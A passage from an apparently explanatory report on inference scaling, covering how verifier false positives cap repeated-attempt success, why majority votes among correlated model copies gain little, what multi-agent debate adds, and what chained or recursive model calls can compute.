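Selection lowered success from 80.5% to 73.0% on CommonGen, where the model has to write a sentence that includes certain concepts. Success was 80.7% with the critics alone, so the comparators caused the drop, probably by preferring sentences that read better over sentences that included every required concept. On patches by the model Gemma-4-31B, comparators chose correctly on 61.0% of tasks, while always choosing the shortest patch would have scored 62.8%. But the shortest-patch rule scored only 29.4% on another model's patches, far below a random pick.

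How well a comparator chooses also depends on what it can see. With one fixed set of patches by Qwen3.6-27B, giving the comparator access to the project's code raised the share of solved tasks from 67.0% to 69.6% and the recovered share of the gain from 24% to 40%.

### Thousands of attempts

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had already found the gap between coverage and selection on a much larger scale, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Coverage kept rising with more attempts for almost every model they tried. On SWE-bench Lite, a related set of tasks that each need changes to only one file, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%.

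The 56% is coverage, because Brown and colleagues used the benchmark's own tests to pick the winning patches. A developer with a new bug has no such tests and must write some or judge the patches another way. The researchers also found that for 11.3% of the tasks, the tests gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same patch.

Without tests, most of the extra coverage did not lead to correct final answers. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried choosing answers by majority vote and with a reward model, a model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of their methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The extra correct answers were too rare to win a vote, and the reward model could not identify them.

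Coverage on MATH may itself overstate a model's ability, because only the final answer is checked. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000, and many of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Guessing works much less well when the answer is a program. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, none of the eight Pythia models solved any problems, even with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect the models had seen too little code in training. Guessing seems to be a smaller problem for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers read 105 of its correct answers to school word problems and found sound reasoning in more than 90%.

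### The ceiling set by false positives

Wrong programs can pass tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined how this affects repeated attempts. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks with both basic and much more thorough tests. They had a model keep trying until a program passed the basic tests, and they then used the thorough tests to check whether it was correct. In one task, a program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A wrong version turned decimals into whole numbers but passed the basic tests because they contained only whole numbers.

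Let p be the share of attempts that are correct, T the probability that the verifier accepts a correct attempt, and F the probability that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt is then correct and accepted with probability pT, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)F. If the system submits one of the accepted attempts at random, the chance that it is correct is

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

More attempts make it likelier that the verifier accepts something, but they don't change the proportion of correct attempts among those it accepts. The expression is therefore a ceiling on success. With p = 0.4, T = 0.9 and F = 0.47, it is 0.36/0.642, or 56%. Iyengar also gives the exact success rate after N attempts, which is the ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, where s is the denominator of the expression above. For the same values of p, T and F:

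| Attempts | Coverage | Success after selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% |
| 2 | 64% | 49% |
| 4 | 87% | 55% |
| 8 | 98% | 56% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 56% |

With a single attempt, a verifier lowers the success rate, because it sometimes rejects a correct attempt and there is no other attempt to use instead. Iyengar found that, with real software agents, filtering a single patch through a model judge lowered the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%.

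In this example, the weak model can never match a stronger model that is right 60% of the time on one attempt. More generally, Stroebl and colleagues state that no number of attempts lets the weak model catch up if the strong model's accuracy on a single attempt is higher than the weak model's accuracy among the programs that pass the verifier. For this reason, many of the weaker models in their experiments could not match GPT-4o.

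The condition depends on the verifier as much as on the model. Halving F in the example raises the ceiling from 56% to 72%, whereas accepting every correct attempt (T = 1) raises it only to 59%. The ceiling applies to a selector that treats all accepted attempts alike. A selector that ranks them, like the tournament of patches, can exceed it if correct attempts tend to rank highest.

Stroebl and colleagues found that, among programs that passed the basic tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. In Iyengar's figures for HumanEval, the basic tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, perhaps because a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right. Both findings can hold because the share of accepted programs that are wrong depends on how often the model is right (p) as well as how often the tests accept a wrong program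 (F). Suppose, with invented accuracies, that Vicuna-7B is right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 85%, and that the tests accept every correct program. Then 12% of Vicuna-7B's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 5% of GPT-4o's.

Extra attempts can do more harm than good if accepting a wrong program is harmful. Stroebl and colleagues modelled Llama 3.1 8B as solving easy tasks 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time, with tests that accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. An accepted program is then correct 96% of the time on an easy task, but only 37% of the time on a hard one. Easy tasks usually yield an accepted program on the first attempt, so the tasks left after a few attempts are mostly hard, and further attempts at them produce more accepted programs that are wrong than correct. In their experiments, when the harm from a wrong program was set at four times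 the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for each of the four models they compared, even if computation was free.

### Asking the verifier again

Asking a model judge about each attempt several times and taking the majority verdict reduces the judge's errors if they are independent. But some wrong answers are convincing, and a judge that accepts one usually accepts it again.

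In the same example, F = 0.47 could be the average over two groups of wrong answers. The judge accepts each answer in the more convincing group, which makes up 60% of the total, on 75% of calls, and each of the others on only 5%. A majority vote over many calls would then accept almost all of the convincing answers and almost none of the rest, raising F to 0.6. If the judge always accepts 90% of the correct answers and always rejects the other 10%, T stays at 0.9 and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. Iyengar proves that, in general, repeated calls lower the ceiling if they multiply F by a larger factor than T.

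Iyengar tested this on recorded verdicts from eight different model judges, treating each call as a random draw from the eight. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine calls instead of one raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling hardly moved, and actual success changed by at most 0.3 points.

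They did help on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A majority of nine calls accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers there, and success rose by 4.8 points with 64 attempts per question. A developer can find out which case applies only by running a trial on answers already known to be right or wrong.

The tournament of patches has the same limitation. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that repeated comparisons can turn even a slight preference for the correct patch into a reliable choice, provided the votes are independent. In their experiment, however, fifteen votes per pair did no better (75.9%) than three (76.2%), apparently because the comparators made their remaining mistakes consistently.

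### Proof checkers, tests and model judges

A proof checker such as Lean accepts no wrong proofs, so F is zero and the ceiling is 100%. If it rejects some correct proofs, the system only needs more attempts. Stroebl and colleagues surveyed twenty papers on verification, and all eight whose verifiers had no false positives used proof checkers. But the guarantee covers only the formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement expresses the intended problem.

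Tests cover only the cases that someone chose to include. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. One task asked for a fast program that finds the dominant eigenvector of a small matrix (a direction that the matrix stretches without turning). The benchmark checked the program's answers on the same nine matrices every time, and timed it on hundreds of others without checking its answers. One program got full marks, but the paper's verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a matrix for which the program's answer violated the equation in the task description.

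Tests can also reject correct work. Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions to 122 CodeContests problems through the benchmark's tests, and for 35 of the problems at least one solution failed. Most of the experiments above use benchmarks like these for scoring, so small differences in coverage or accuracy may partly reflect faults in the tests.

Model judges can be used on almost any task but have the highest error rates. They do better when they can run checks. Sun and colleagues gave the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, two ways to choose among five recorded attempts at each Terminal-Bench task. When it only read the records, it picked a passing attempt on 74 of the 89 tasks. When it listed the requirements and ran checks in the environment the agent had left behind, it picked one on 80. At least one attempt had passed on 86. The scoring probably favours the method that runs checks, because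 a task counted as solved if any attempt tied for first place had passed, and that method's coarse verdicts allow more ties. The best published result for a judge that only reads was about 78 tasks, using a different model.

In two of its six misses, the checking judge accepted a failing attempt because its checks relied on what the agent had left in the environment. In another two, it read a requirement too literally and rejected the only passing attempt. In the last two, it could not run the decisive checks.

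### Small verifiers trained on mistakes

A judge can also improve through training, and it need not be as large as the agent it judges. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained it on about 1,900 agent runs in which every step was labeled right or wrong, and it learned to go through a run step by step and mark the mistakes. Given several attempts, the scaffold keeps the one Scout rates most likely to be correct.

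On Terminal-Bench 2.0, using Scout to select from five attempts per task gave a score of 90.2%, while a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6, a far larger model, scored 81.8%. Larger models not trained for this selection chose less well from the same attempts, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reaching 84.3% and Gemini 3 Flash 80.9%. Large models also often fail to find mistakes. In a separate test of six leading models, none located the first mistake in more than a third of the failed software and terminal runs.

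The gain on SWE-bench Verified was much smaller. With about three attempts per task, Scout reached 78.0%, compared with 75.6% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 and 76.8% for one by Gemini 3.5 Flash. Rahman and colleagues note that most of Scout's training runs came from terminal tasks, which would explain the difference. The Terminal-Bench gain is also only seven or eight tasks out of 89. Still, the result is good evidence that a weak model trained on labelled failures can choose well among a strong model's attempts. People supplied the labels, so the team's success depends partly on human judgment about what counts as a mistake.

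### Parallel attempts in formal proof

Many attempts should help most in formal proof, because the checker can identify a correct proof if any attempt produces one. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, given enough attempts, solved more of 130 formal mathematics problems than GPT-4o did with one attempt at each.

The largest recent case is OpenAI's September 2026 proof that solutions to the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort used roughly 10,000 agents and cost "millions of dollars". The Next Web reports that it took 88 hours.

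These figures count agents, hours and money, but not how many complete proofs the agents attempted or how many Lean rejected, so nobody can calculate a success rate per attempt from them. The agents also didn't make 10,000 independent attempts. TechSpot reports that groups of agents pursued different lines of reasoning and that OpenAI's researchers carried useful ideas from one group to another. The agents used Lean to check logical steps, which would have let them discard faulty arguments without a human reader. But people helped decide which ideas spread, so the proof is weak evidence for what copies and a checker can do alone.

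Lean had a different role in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, where it certified arguments that the model had already found. The results include new bounds on sphere packing and the existence of non-sofic groups, a central open question in group theory. After the model found the solutions, people used it to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000, far less than the Navier–Stokes effort. That figure does not establish how many attempts the model made or how it recognised the good ones before Lean confirmed them.

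## Voting and debate among copies that share their mistakes

Many tasks have neither a proof checker nor a test suite. A developer with ten answers to such a task can still pick the most common one, which takes almost no computation. The classic argument for this is a theorem that the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem applies to a group voting on questions that each have one right and one wrong answer. It assumes that every voter does better than chance and that the voters err independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows (Kohli, 2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*).

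If three voters are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time, because all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). With five such voters, the majority is right 83.7% of the time; with eleven, it is right 92.2% of the time; and with 101, it is wrong only about once in 77,000 questions. If voters are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate, as in the earlier example of a step on which most copies make the same mistake.

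### Why separate copies are not independent voters

Copies of a model make correlated errors even when a scaffold keeps them from seeing each other's answers, because they all have the same weights and therefore the same chance of success on any given question. When one copy gets a question wrong, the question is probably hard for this model, so the other copies are more likely to get it wrong too.

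We can measure this by scoring each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The correlation of correctness, r, is the correlation between two voters' scores over many questions. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if the two voters are always right or wrong together. The table shows three invented models that each give the right answer 70% of the time.

| Chance of success per question | r between two copies | Accuracy of one copy | Accuracy of a very large vote |
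|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every question | 0 | 70% | 100% |
| 90% on three quarters of the questions, 10% on the rest | 0.57 | 70% | 75% |
| 100% on 70% of the questions, 0% on the rest | 1 | 70% | 70% |

As in Checkers Jumping, voting removes occasional slips but keeps the mistakes that the model makes on most runs.

### The effective number of votes

Let v be the variance of one voter's score. The sum of N scores has variance Nv, plus rv for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of voters. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average score:

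(v/N)(1 + (N − 1)r)

The average of n independent scores has variance v/n. The two are equal when

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

This n is the effective number of votes. For 100 copies with r = 0.3, it is 100/30.7, or about three. Adding more copies can't raise it above 1/r, which is about 3.3 here. The formula comes from survey sampling, where ten people from one village give a pollster less information than ten people from ten villages.

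### The limit for infinitely many voters

The effective number of votes describes how much the average score fluctuates, and it predicts the accuracy of a vote only roughly. A model with a shared factor gives an exact limit. Each voter i has a hidden score on each question:

Zᵢ = √ρ · W + √(1 − ρ) · Uᵢ

W is the part that all voters share, such as how misleading the question is, and Uᵢ is the voter's own luck. W and the Uᵢ are independent standard normal random numbers, and ρ is the latent correlation. A voter errs if Zᵢ falls below Φ⁻¹(e), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. This threshold gives each voter an error rate of e.

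As the group grows, the voters' own luck averages out, but the shared part stays. With infinitely many voters, the majority is wrong whenever √ρ · W alone is below the threshold. The probability of that is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

If each voter has an error rate of 30% and the latent correlation between voters is 0.5, a majority vote is still wrong about 23% of the time even with infinitely many voters. At a correlation of 0.25, it is wrong about 15% of the time. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) derives this limit for majority votes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that even the best possible rule for combining yes-or-no votes has the same limit if all voters are equally accurate and equally correlated.

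The effective-votes formula uses r, the correlation between voters' marked answers, while the shared-factor limit uses ρ, the correlation between their hidden scores, which is usually larger. In the shared-factor model, voters with a 30% error rate and a ρ of 0.5 have an r of about 0.32, so many such voters are equivalent to about three independent ones. A majority of three independent voters would be wrong 21.6% of the time, close to the 23% above.

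Confusing r with the latent correlation can lead to large errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured an r of 0.53 and a latent correlation of 0.78 on the same answers to mathematics problems. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used r in a formula that requires the latent correlation. As a result, the models seemed to all fail together 32 times as often as the shared-factor model predicts, when the true factor was about 2.5.

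### How often different models make the same mistake

Models from different companies can also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they had different developers and architectures. Some of this agreement may come from questions whose official answer is wrong.

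*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. A majority vote of all 15 scored only 0.843, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's weak result to these shared errors. Unequal quality probably contributed too, since the worst model, which scored 0.577, had a vote that counted as much as the best model's. The vote still beat the average model by about ten points. The 98.4% probably includes some lucky guesses, as coverage on MATH did.

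Kohli tested nine models from seven families as judges of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority opinion of 100 people counted as the right answer. The judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, about four points more than the average judge but practically the same as the best judge's 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent.

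Even unanimous verdicts in Kohli's test were right only 91% of the time. More complex ways of weighting the judges' votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when Kohli used the right answers in the weighting. Many of the sentences were ambiguous enough for people to disagree, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But the effective number of votes was also about two when the task was to choose the better of two replies.

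### Why the average correlation is not enough

Two groups of models can have the same accuracy and the same r for every pair, yet give very different results when combined. Suppose models A, B and C each get two of four questions wrong.

| Question | Group 1: models that fail | Group 2: models that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | none |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

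In both groups, r is zero for every pair. A majority vote gets three questions right in Group 1 and one in Group 2. A perfect selector would get three right in Group 1 and all four in Group 2.

Chen proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often three or more models all fail together. That rate determines the group's coverage, the share of problems that at least one model gets right, and no vote or selector can score higher than coverage. In a group of 67 models, all were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so coverage was 94.8%, while the best single model scored 83.6%. The shared-factor model predicted joint failure on only about seven problems, so it may underestimate how often large groups fail together.

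Multiple-choice questions can hide failures that models share, because a model can pick the right option by random guessing, which seldom works on open questions. On 79 science questions with answer options, at least one model answered each question correctly. When Chen asked the same questions without the options, there were ten that every model got wrong.

### Direct tests of copies

None of these figures applies directly to a team of copies. Li and Hai had 28 models accept or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, short programs and answers to questions that invite misconceptions. Each model judged every item three times at a temperature of 0.7, which makes its word choice partly random.

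The latent correlation between runs of the same model had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, compared with about 0.6 for open models from different families. If each voter has a 30% error rate, the shared-factor limit on a majority vote's error rate is about 28% for copies, using the mean correlation, and 25% for different models. In practice, a vote of three copies reduced Li and Hai's loss, which combines wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, by only 0.001, while the average loss for majority votes was about 0.6.

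Chen also found error correlations of 0.80 between copies of one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. At a correlation of 0.80, even an unlimited number of copies is equivalent to only 1.25 independent votes.

Voting among copies does help on some tasks. In *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), a vote among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, raised accuracy from 81.4% to 99.0% on arithmetic and from 87.1% to 94.0% on school word problems, but only from 78.7% to 79.4% on professional medicine. This is probably because arithmetic errors are mostly slips, which change from run to run, while a medical fact that one copy lacks is usually missing from the others too. Li and Hai's accept-or-reject verdicts may also leave less room for slips than a multi-step calculation, which would help explain why the verdicts were so highly correlated.

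### How debate works

Multi-agent debate is meant to use the reasoning that a plain vote discards. Each copy first answers the question alone. The scaffold then shows each copy the others' answers and asks it to answer again. After a fixed number of these rounds, a majority vote decides the final answer.

Du and colleagues reported in 2023 that debate made models more factual and better at reasoning. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) reports that later studies found that debate does not reliably beat a plain vote, and that a single agent with a good prompt often does as well as the best discussion.

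Choi and colleagues compared votes taken before and after debate to find out how much the discussion itself contributes. The table shows average accuracy over seven sets of questions, using five copies of the same model, with each copy seeing all the others' answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
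| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

With Llama, debate scored up to seven points higher than a single copy. A vote without debate scored higher still and needed fewer calls, so comparing debate only with a single copy would have overstated its benefit. Debate scored higher than the plain vote on a few sets of questions. On common-sense questions, for example, Qwen reached 85.7% with two rounds of debate and 83.0% with the plain vote.

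### Why debate alone need not help

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model that works like drawing balls from urns. Suppose each of five copies has an urn with seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one. Each copy draws a ball, gives that answer and puts the ball back. It then adds one ball for each of the five copies' answers, including its own.

On average, 3.5 of the five new balls are for the right answer. The expected share of right balls is therefore (7 + 3.5)/15, or 70%, the same as before the debate. A round with four right answers raises the share to 73%, and a round with two lowers it to 60%. The gains and losses cancel out on average over all possible rounds, so mathematicians call this kind of process a martingale.

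Debate also makes the copies less independent. All five urns receive the same new balls, so a bad round pushes every copy toward the wrong answer. In this example, one round of debate lowers the vote's accuracy from 83.7% to 82.6%, although each copy is still right 70% of the time on average.

In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual copies did stay roughly constant from round to round. But on arithmetic, five rounds of debate lowered the accuracy of Qwen's vote from 99.0% to 67.0%, well below a single copy's accuracy. For some reason, wrong answers spread more easily than right ones in that test, which the urn model doesn't predict.

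The proof requires that the answers a copy sees are, on average, as likely to be right as its own. Identical copies that all see each other meet this condition. The proof also assumes that a copy only counts the answers and ignores the reasoning behind them. If right answers come with more convincing arguments than wrong ones, the copies' beliefs should move towards the truth.

Choi and colleagues tested how much such a bias could help by freezing a copy's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68.3%, compared with 50.0% for ordinary debate and 54.0% for a plain vote. This method requires knowing the right answer, so it can't be used on new questions. The usable versions, in which copies keep answers that match the majority or sometimes switch to the majority's answer, averaged about 76% at best across tests, slightly below the plain vote.

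### Checking the evidence where the copies disagree

A team of agents can choose a right answer over a larger number of wrong ones if it compares the reasoning behind them. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) split each agent's reasoning into steps and merge the steps that mean the same thing, which produces a tree that branches wherever the agents disagree. At each branch, another model reads the shared steps so far and the next few steps on each side, then chooses the better-supported side.

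This method was more accurate than a majority vote by about 3.2 percentage points, averaged over four kinds of team and four sets of questions. On school word problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, it recovered the right answer 65% of the time. A judge that read complete solutions did no better than a vote, so much of the gain probably comes from pointing the judge at the exact step in dispute. Some may also come from training, because Yang and colleagues trained the judging model on examples with known answers to stop it from siding with the majority.

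Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had the agents from a failed multi-agent session investigate which part of the system had caused the failure. This is harder to check than a disputed calculation, which another copy can redo. The agents did best when each reviewed the session alone and then voted in private, which beat a single outside judge in all nine combinations of model and test. When the agents read each other's assessments before voting, they tended to agree on a culprit, often the wrong one. Letting them question each other broke up that agreement but did not restore the lost accuracy.

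### Different prompts

The easiest way to make copies less alike is to change their prompts. Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B different roles, such as doctor, psychologist and programmer. On professional medicine questions, the vote's accuracy rose from 79.4% to 82.4%, and some debates reached about 84%. On school word problems, a team with a different set of roles scored 93.7%, compared with 94.0% without roles.

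*SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judges, each a model paired with a prompt, that checks product data for online shops. The panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new prompt added little compared with a new family. Discarding suspect replies, as MAKER did, can also remove some shared errors, but only those with a visible sign such as unusual length.

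### Different models

Mixing models brings larger gains if they are about equally good. Chen compared a vote of three different models with a vote of three copies of the best one, and the mixed vote was right 2.7 percentage points more often on average. On mathematics problems, where the models' errors were more strongly correlated, the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

When models differ in quality, combining their votes is usually less accurate than using the best model alone. Chen tested all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models, and on a hard set of questions a group's vote was on average ten points less accurate than its best member. A developer who has one good model and two mediocre ones should therefore not give their votes equal weight.

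A lower correlation can also fail to reduce the mistakes that matter. Suppose two models check claims, and a false claim gets through only if both accept it. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the share that gets through is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors (r) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. But if the new second model accepts 25% of false claims, the share is 9.5%, which removes most of the benefit. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found much the same with 15 models, reading each model's verdicts from its internal activity. With one method of reading the verdicts, pairing models from different families lowered r from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both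 accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

### Choosing and weighting models for diversity

A developer with many models to choose from can also measure which of them fail on different questions. Turkmen and colleagues built teams one model at a time, adding at each step the model that contributed the most new information about the right answer. On medical questions, their best team of five had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. A rule that only avoided similar models had a higher error rate, about 17.3%, because it included weak models.

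Giving less weight to models from large families has a similarly small effect. Bugaud (2026, *Hidden Clones*) studied 17 models that answer questions about images and found that they were equivalent to between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters. Five of the 17 belonged to one family and could outvote better models when the five shared a mistake. Correcting the weights for family size and quality raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. Using a small program trained to score the candidate answers raised it by 0.6 to 2.5 points.

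Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, chose teams of models without using marked answers. They collected replies from 38 models to the same open-ended prompts and measured how much structure each pair of models shared by comparing how well their texts compressed together and apart. Models that shared less structure also tended to share fewer wrong answers on unrelated tests. Teams of five chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable teams. The number of right answers rose only slightly, because a team answers only if at least three members agree, and most of the avoided errors became unanswered questions. A developer can pass those questions to a person or a stronger model.

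## What chained and recursive calls can compute that one call cannot

Copies that divide a task instead of voting on it can solve some problems that a single copy seems unable to solve when it must answer immediately. Complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, helps explain why. In principle, a single copy gains the same power if it is allowed to write down its intermediate steps.

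Tracking a ball under shuffled cups is a good example. Five cups stand at positions 1 to 5, and the ball starts at position 1. Someone swaps the cups at positions 1 and 3, then 2 and 5, 3 and 4, 1 and 2, 4 and 5, 2 and 3, 1 and 5, and finally 1 and 2. After these eight swaps, the ball is at position 2.

### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines information from different parts of the text, and a small network processes the result. A layer works on all positions in the text at once, but the layers run one after another, and one pass through the stack produces one new token. Developers fix the number of layers in advance, so a longer list of swaps adds parallel work to a pass but no consecutive steps.

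Some newer designs run the same layers several times within a pass, a technique known as recurrent depth. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra uses it. The number of consecutive steps still seems modest. According to IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put the computational depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, at less than twice that of GPT-4.

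Theorists use circuits, which are networks of simple gates, to describe the limit of a single pass. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth, the longest path from input to output, stays the same as the input grows. The number of gates may grow only polynomially, for example with the square or cube of the input length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, and may have any number of inputs. Adding numbers and counting are both in TC⁰.

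A transformer's single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the number of digits in its calculations grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains the proof, which replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit of fixed depth and connects the circuits. The number of layers is fixed, so the combined circuit also has fixed depth, as TC⁰ requires.

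A suitable network could still solve the eight-swap puzzle in one pass. Its first layer could combine neighbouring swaps into four pairs, the second could combine those pairs into two halves, and the third could combine the halves. But this method needs ten layers for 1,024 swaps and twenty for about a million, so a network with a fixed number of layers can use it only up to a certain number of swaps.

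### Writing down intermediate steps

A model can avoid this limit by writing intermediate results (a chain of thought), because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass. For the cups, it can write the ball's position after each swap: 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 1, 2. Each number depends only on the previous number and one swap. A scaffold can do the same with a chain of eight calls, each taking a position and a swap and returning the new position. MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi this way.

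The power gained depends on how the number of steps grows with the input length n. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main results for models whose precision grows with the logarithm of n:

| Intermediate steps | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | All that take linear time, and none that need more than quadratic time |
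| Any polynomial in n | Exactly those solvable in polynomial time |

The last row covers most of what people regard as practical computation. In its proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine. To read the tape at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the earlier movements to work out that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol the machine wrote then.

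The theorem assumes that the context can hold all the steps, that the attention mechanism is a simplified one that averages over the best-matching positions, and that the mathematician chooses the weights.

In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) also object that many such proofs construct a different transformer for each maximum input length, while people use one fixed model. They prove that no single transformer with fixed precision can do arithmetic on inputs of unlimited length, even with a chain of thought. The transformer's codes for token positions eventually repeat, and very small attention weights get rounded to zero. A scaffold that calls transformers in a loop, with an external memory and simple tools, has no such limit.

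Qiao and colleagues also consider unlimited precision. In a transformer with L layers, changing one token of an n-token input changes the final output by at most a constant times

(ln n)ᴸ⁻¹ / n

This expression tends to zero as n grows, so in an extremely long list of swaps, changing one swap would hardly affect the output, even though it can change where the ball ends up. But for a 60-layer model, the expression stays above 1 until the input reaches about 10¹⁵⁰ tokens. The result therefore concerns the limit of infinitely long inputs and has little bearing on context windows of a million tokens.

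### Three rounds instead of eight

A chain of eight calls is slow because each call has to wait for the one before. A tree of calls can work on different parts of the list at the same time. A call that gets only swaps 5 and 6 isn't given the ball's position after swap 4, so it has to work out where a ball starting in each of the five positions would end up. The next round of calls combines these answers in pairs.

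| Round | Swaps covered | Where balls starting at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 end up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 |
| 1 | 3–4 | 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 |
| 1 | 5–6 | 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 |
| 1 | 7–8 | 5, 1, 3, 4, 2 |
| 2 | 1–4 | 4, 5, 2, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 5–8 | 5, 3, 1, 2, 4 |
| 3 | 1–8 | 2, 4, 3, 1, 5 |

In round 2, for example, the first call finds that two swaps move a ball from position 1 to position 3, and the next two move it to position 4. The final row gives position 2 for the ball that started at position 1, the same answer as the chain.

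The tree takes seven calls in three rounds, while the chain takes eight calls in eight rounds. For 1,024 swaps, the tree takes ten rounds and the chain takes 1,024. The tree does more total work because each call tracks five positions instead of one.

Repeating layers inside the model can have the same effect as the tree. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) shows that the number of steps a chain of thought needs grows at most in proportion to the number of operations in the computation. A model that loops its layers needs only as many loops as there are operations in the longest dependent sequence, if it is large enough to do independent operations in parallel. For the cups, that would mean about eight written steps or three loops.

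### Which limits are proved

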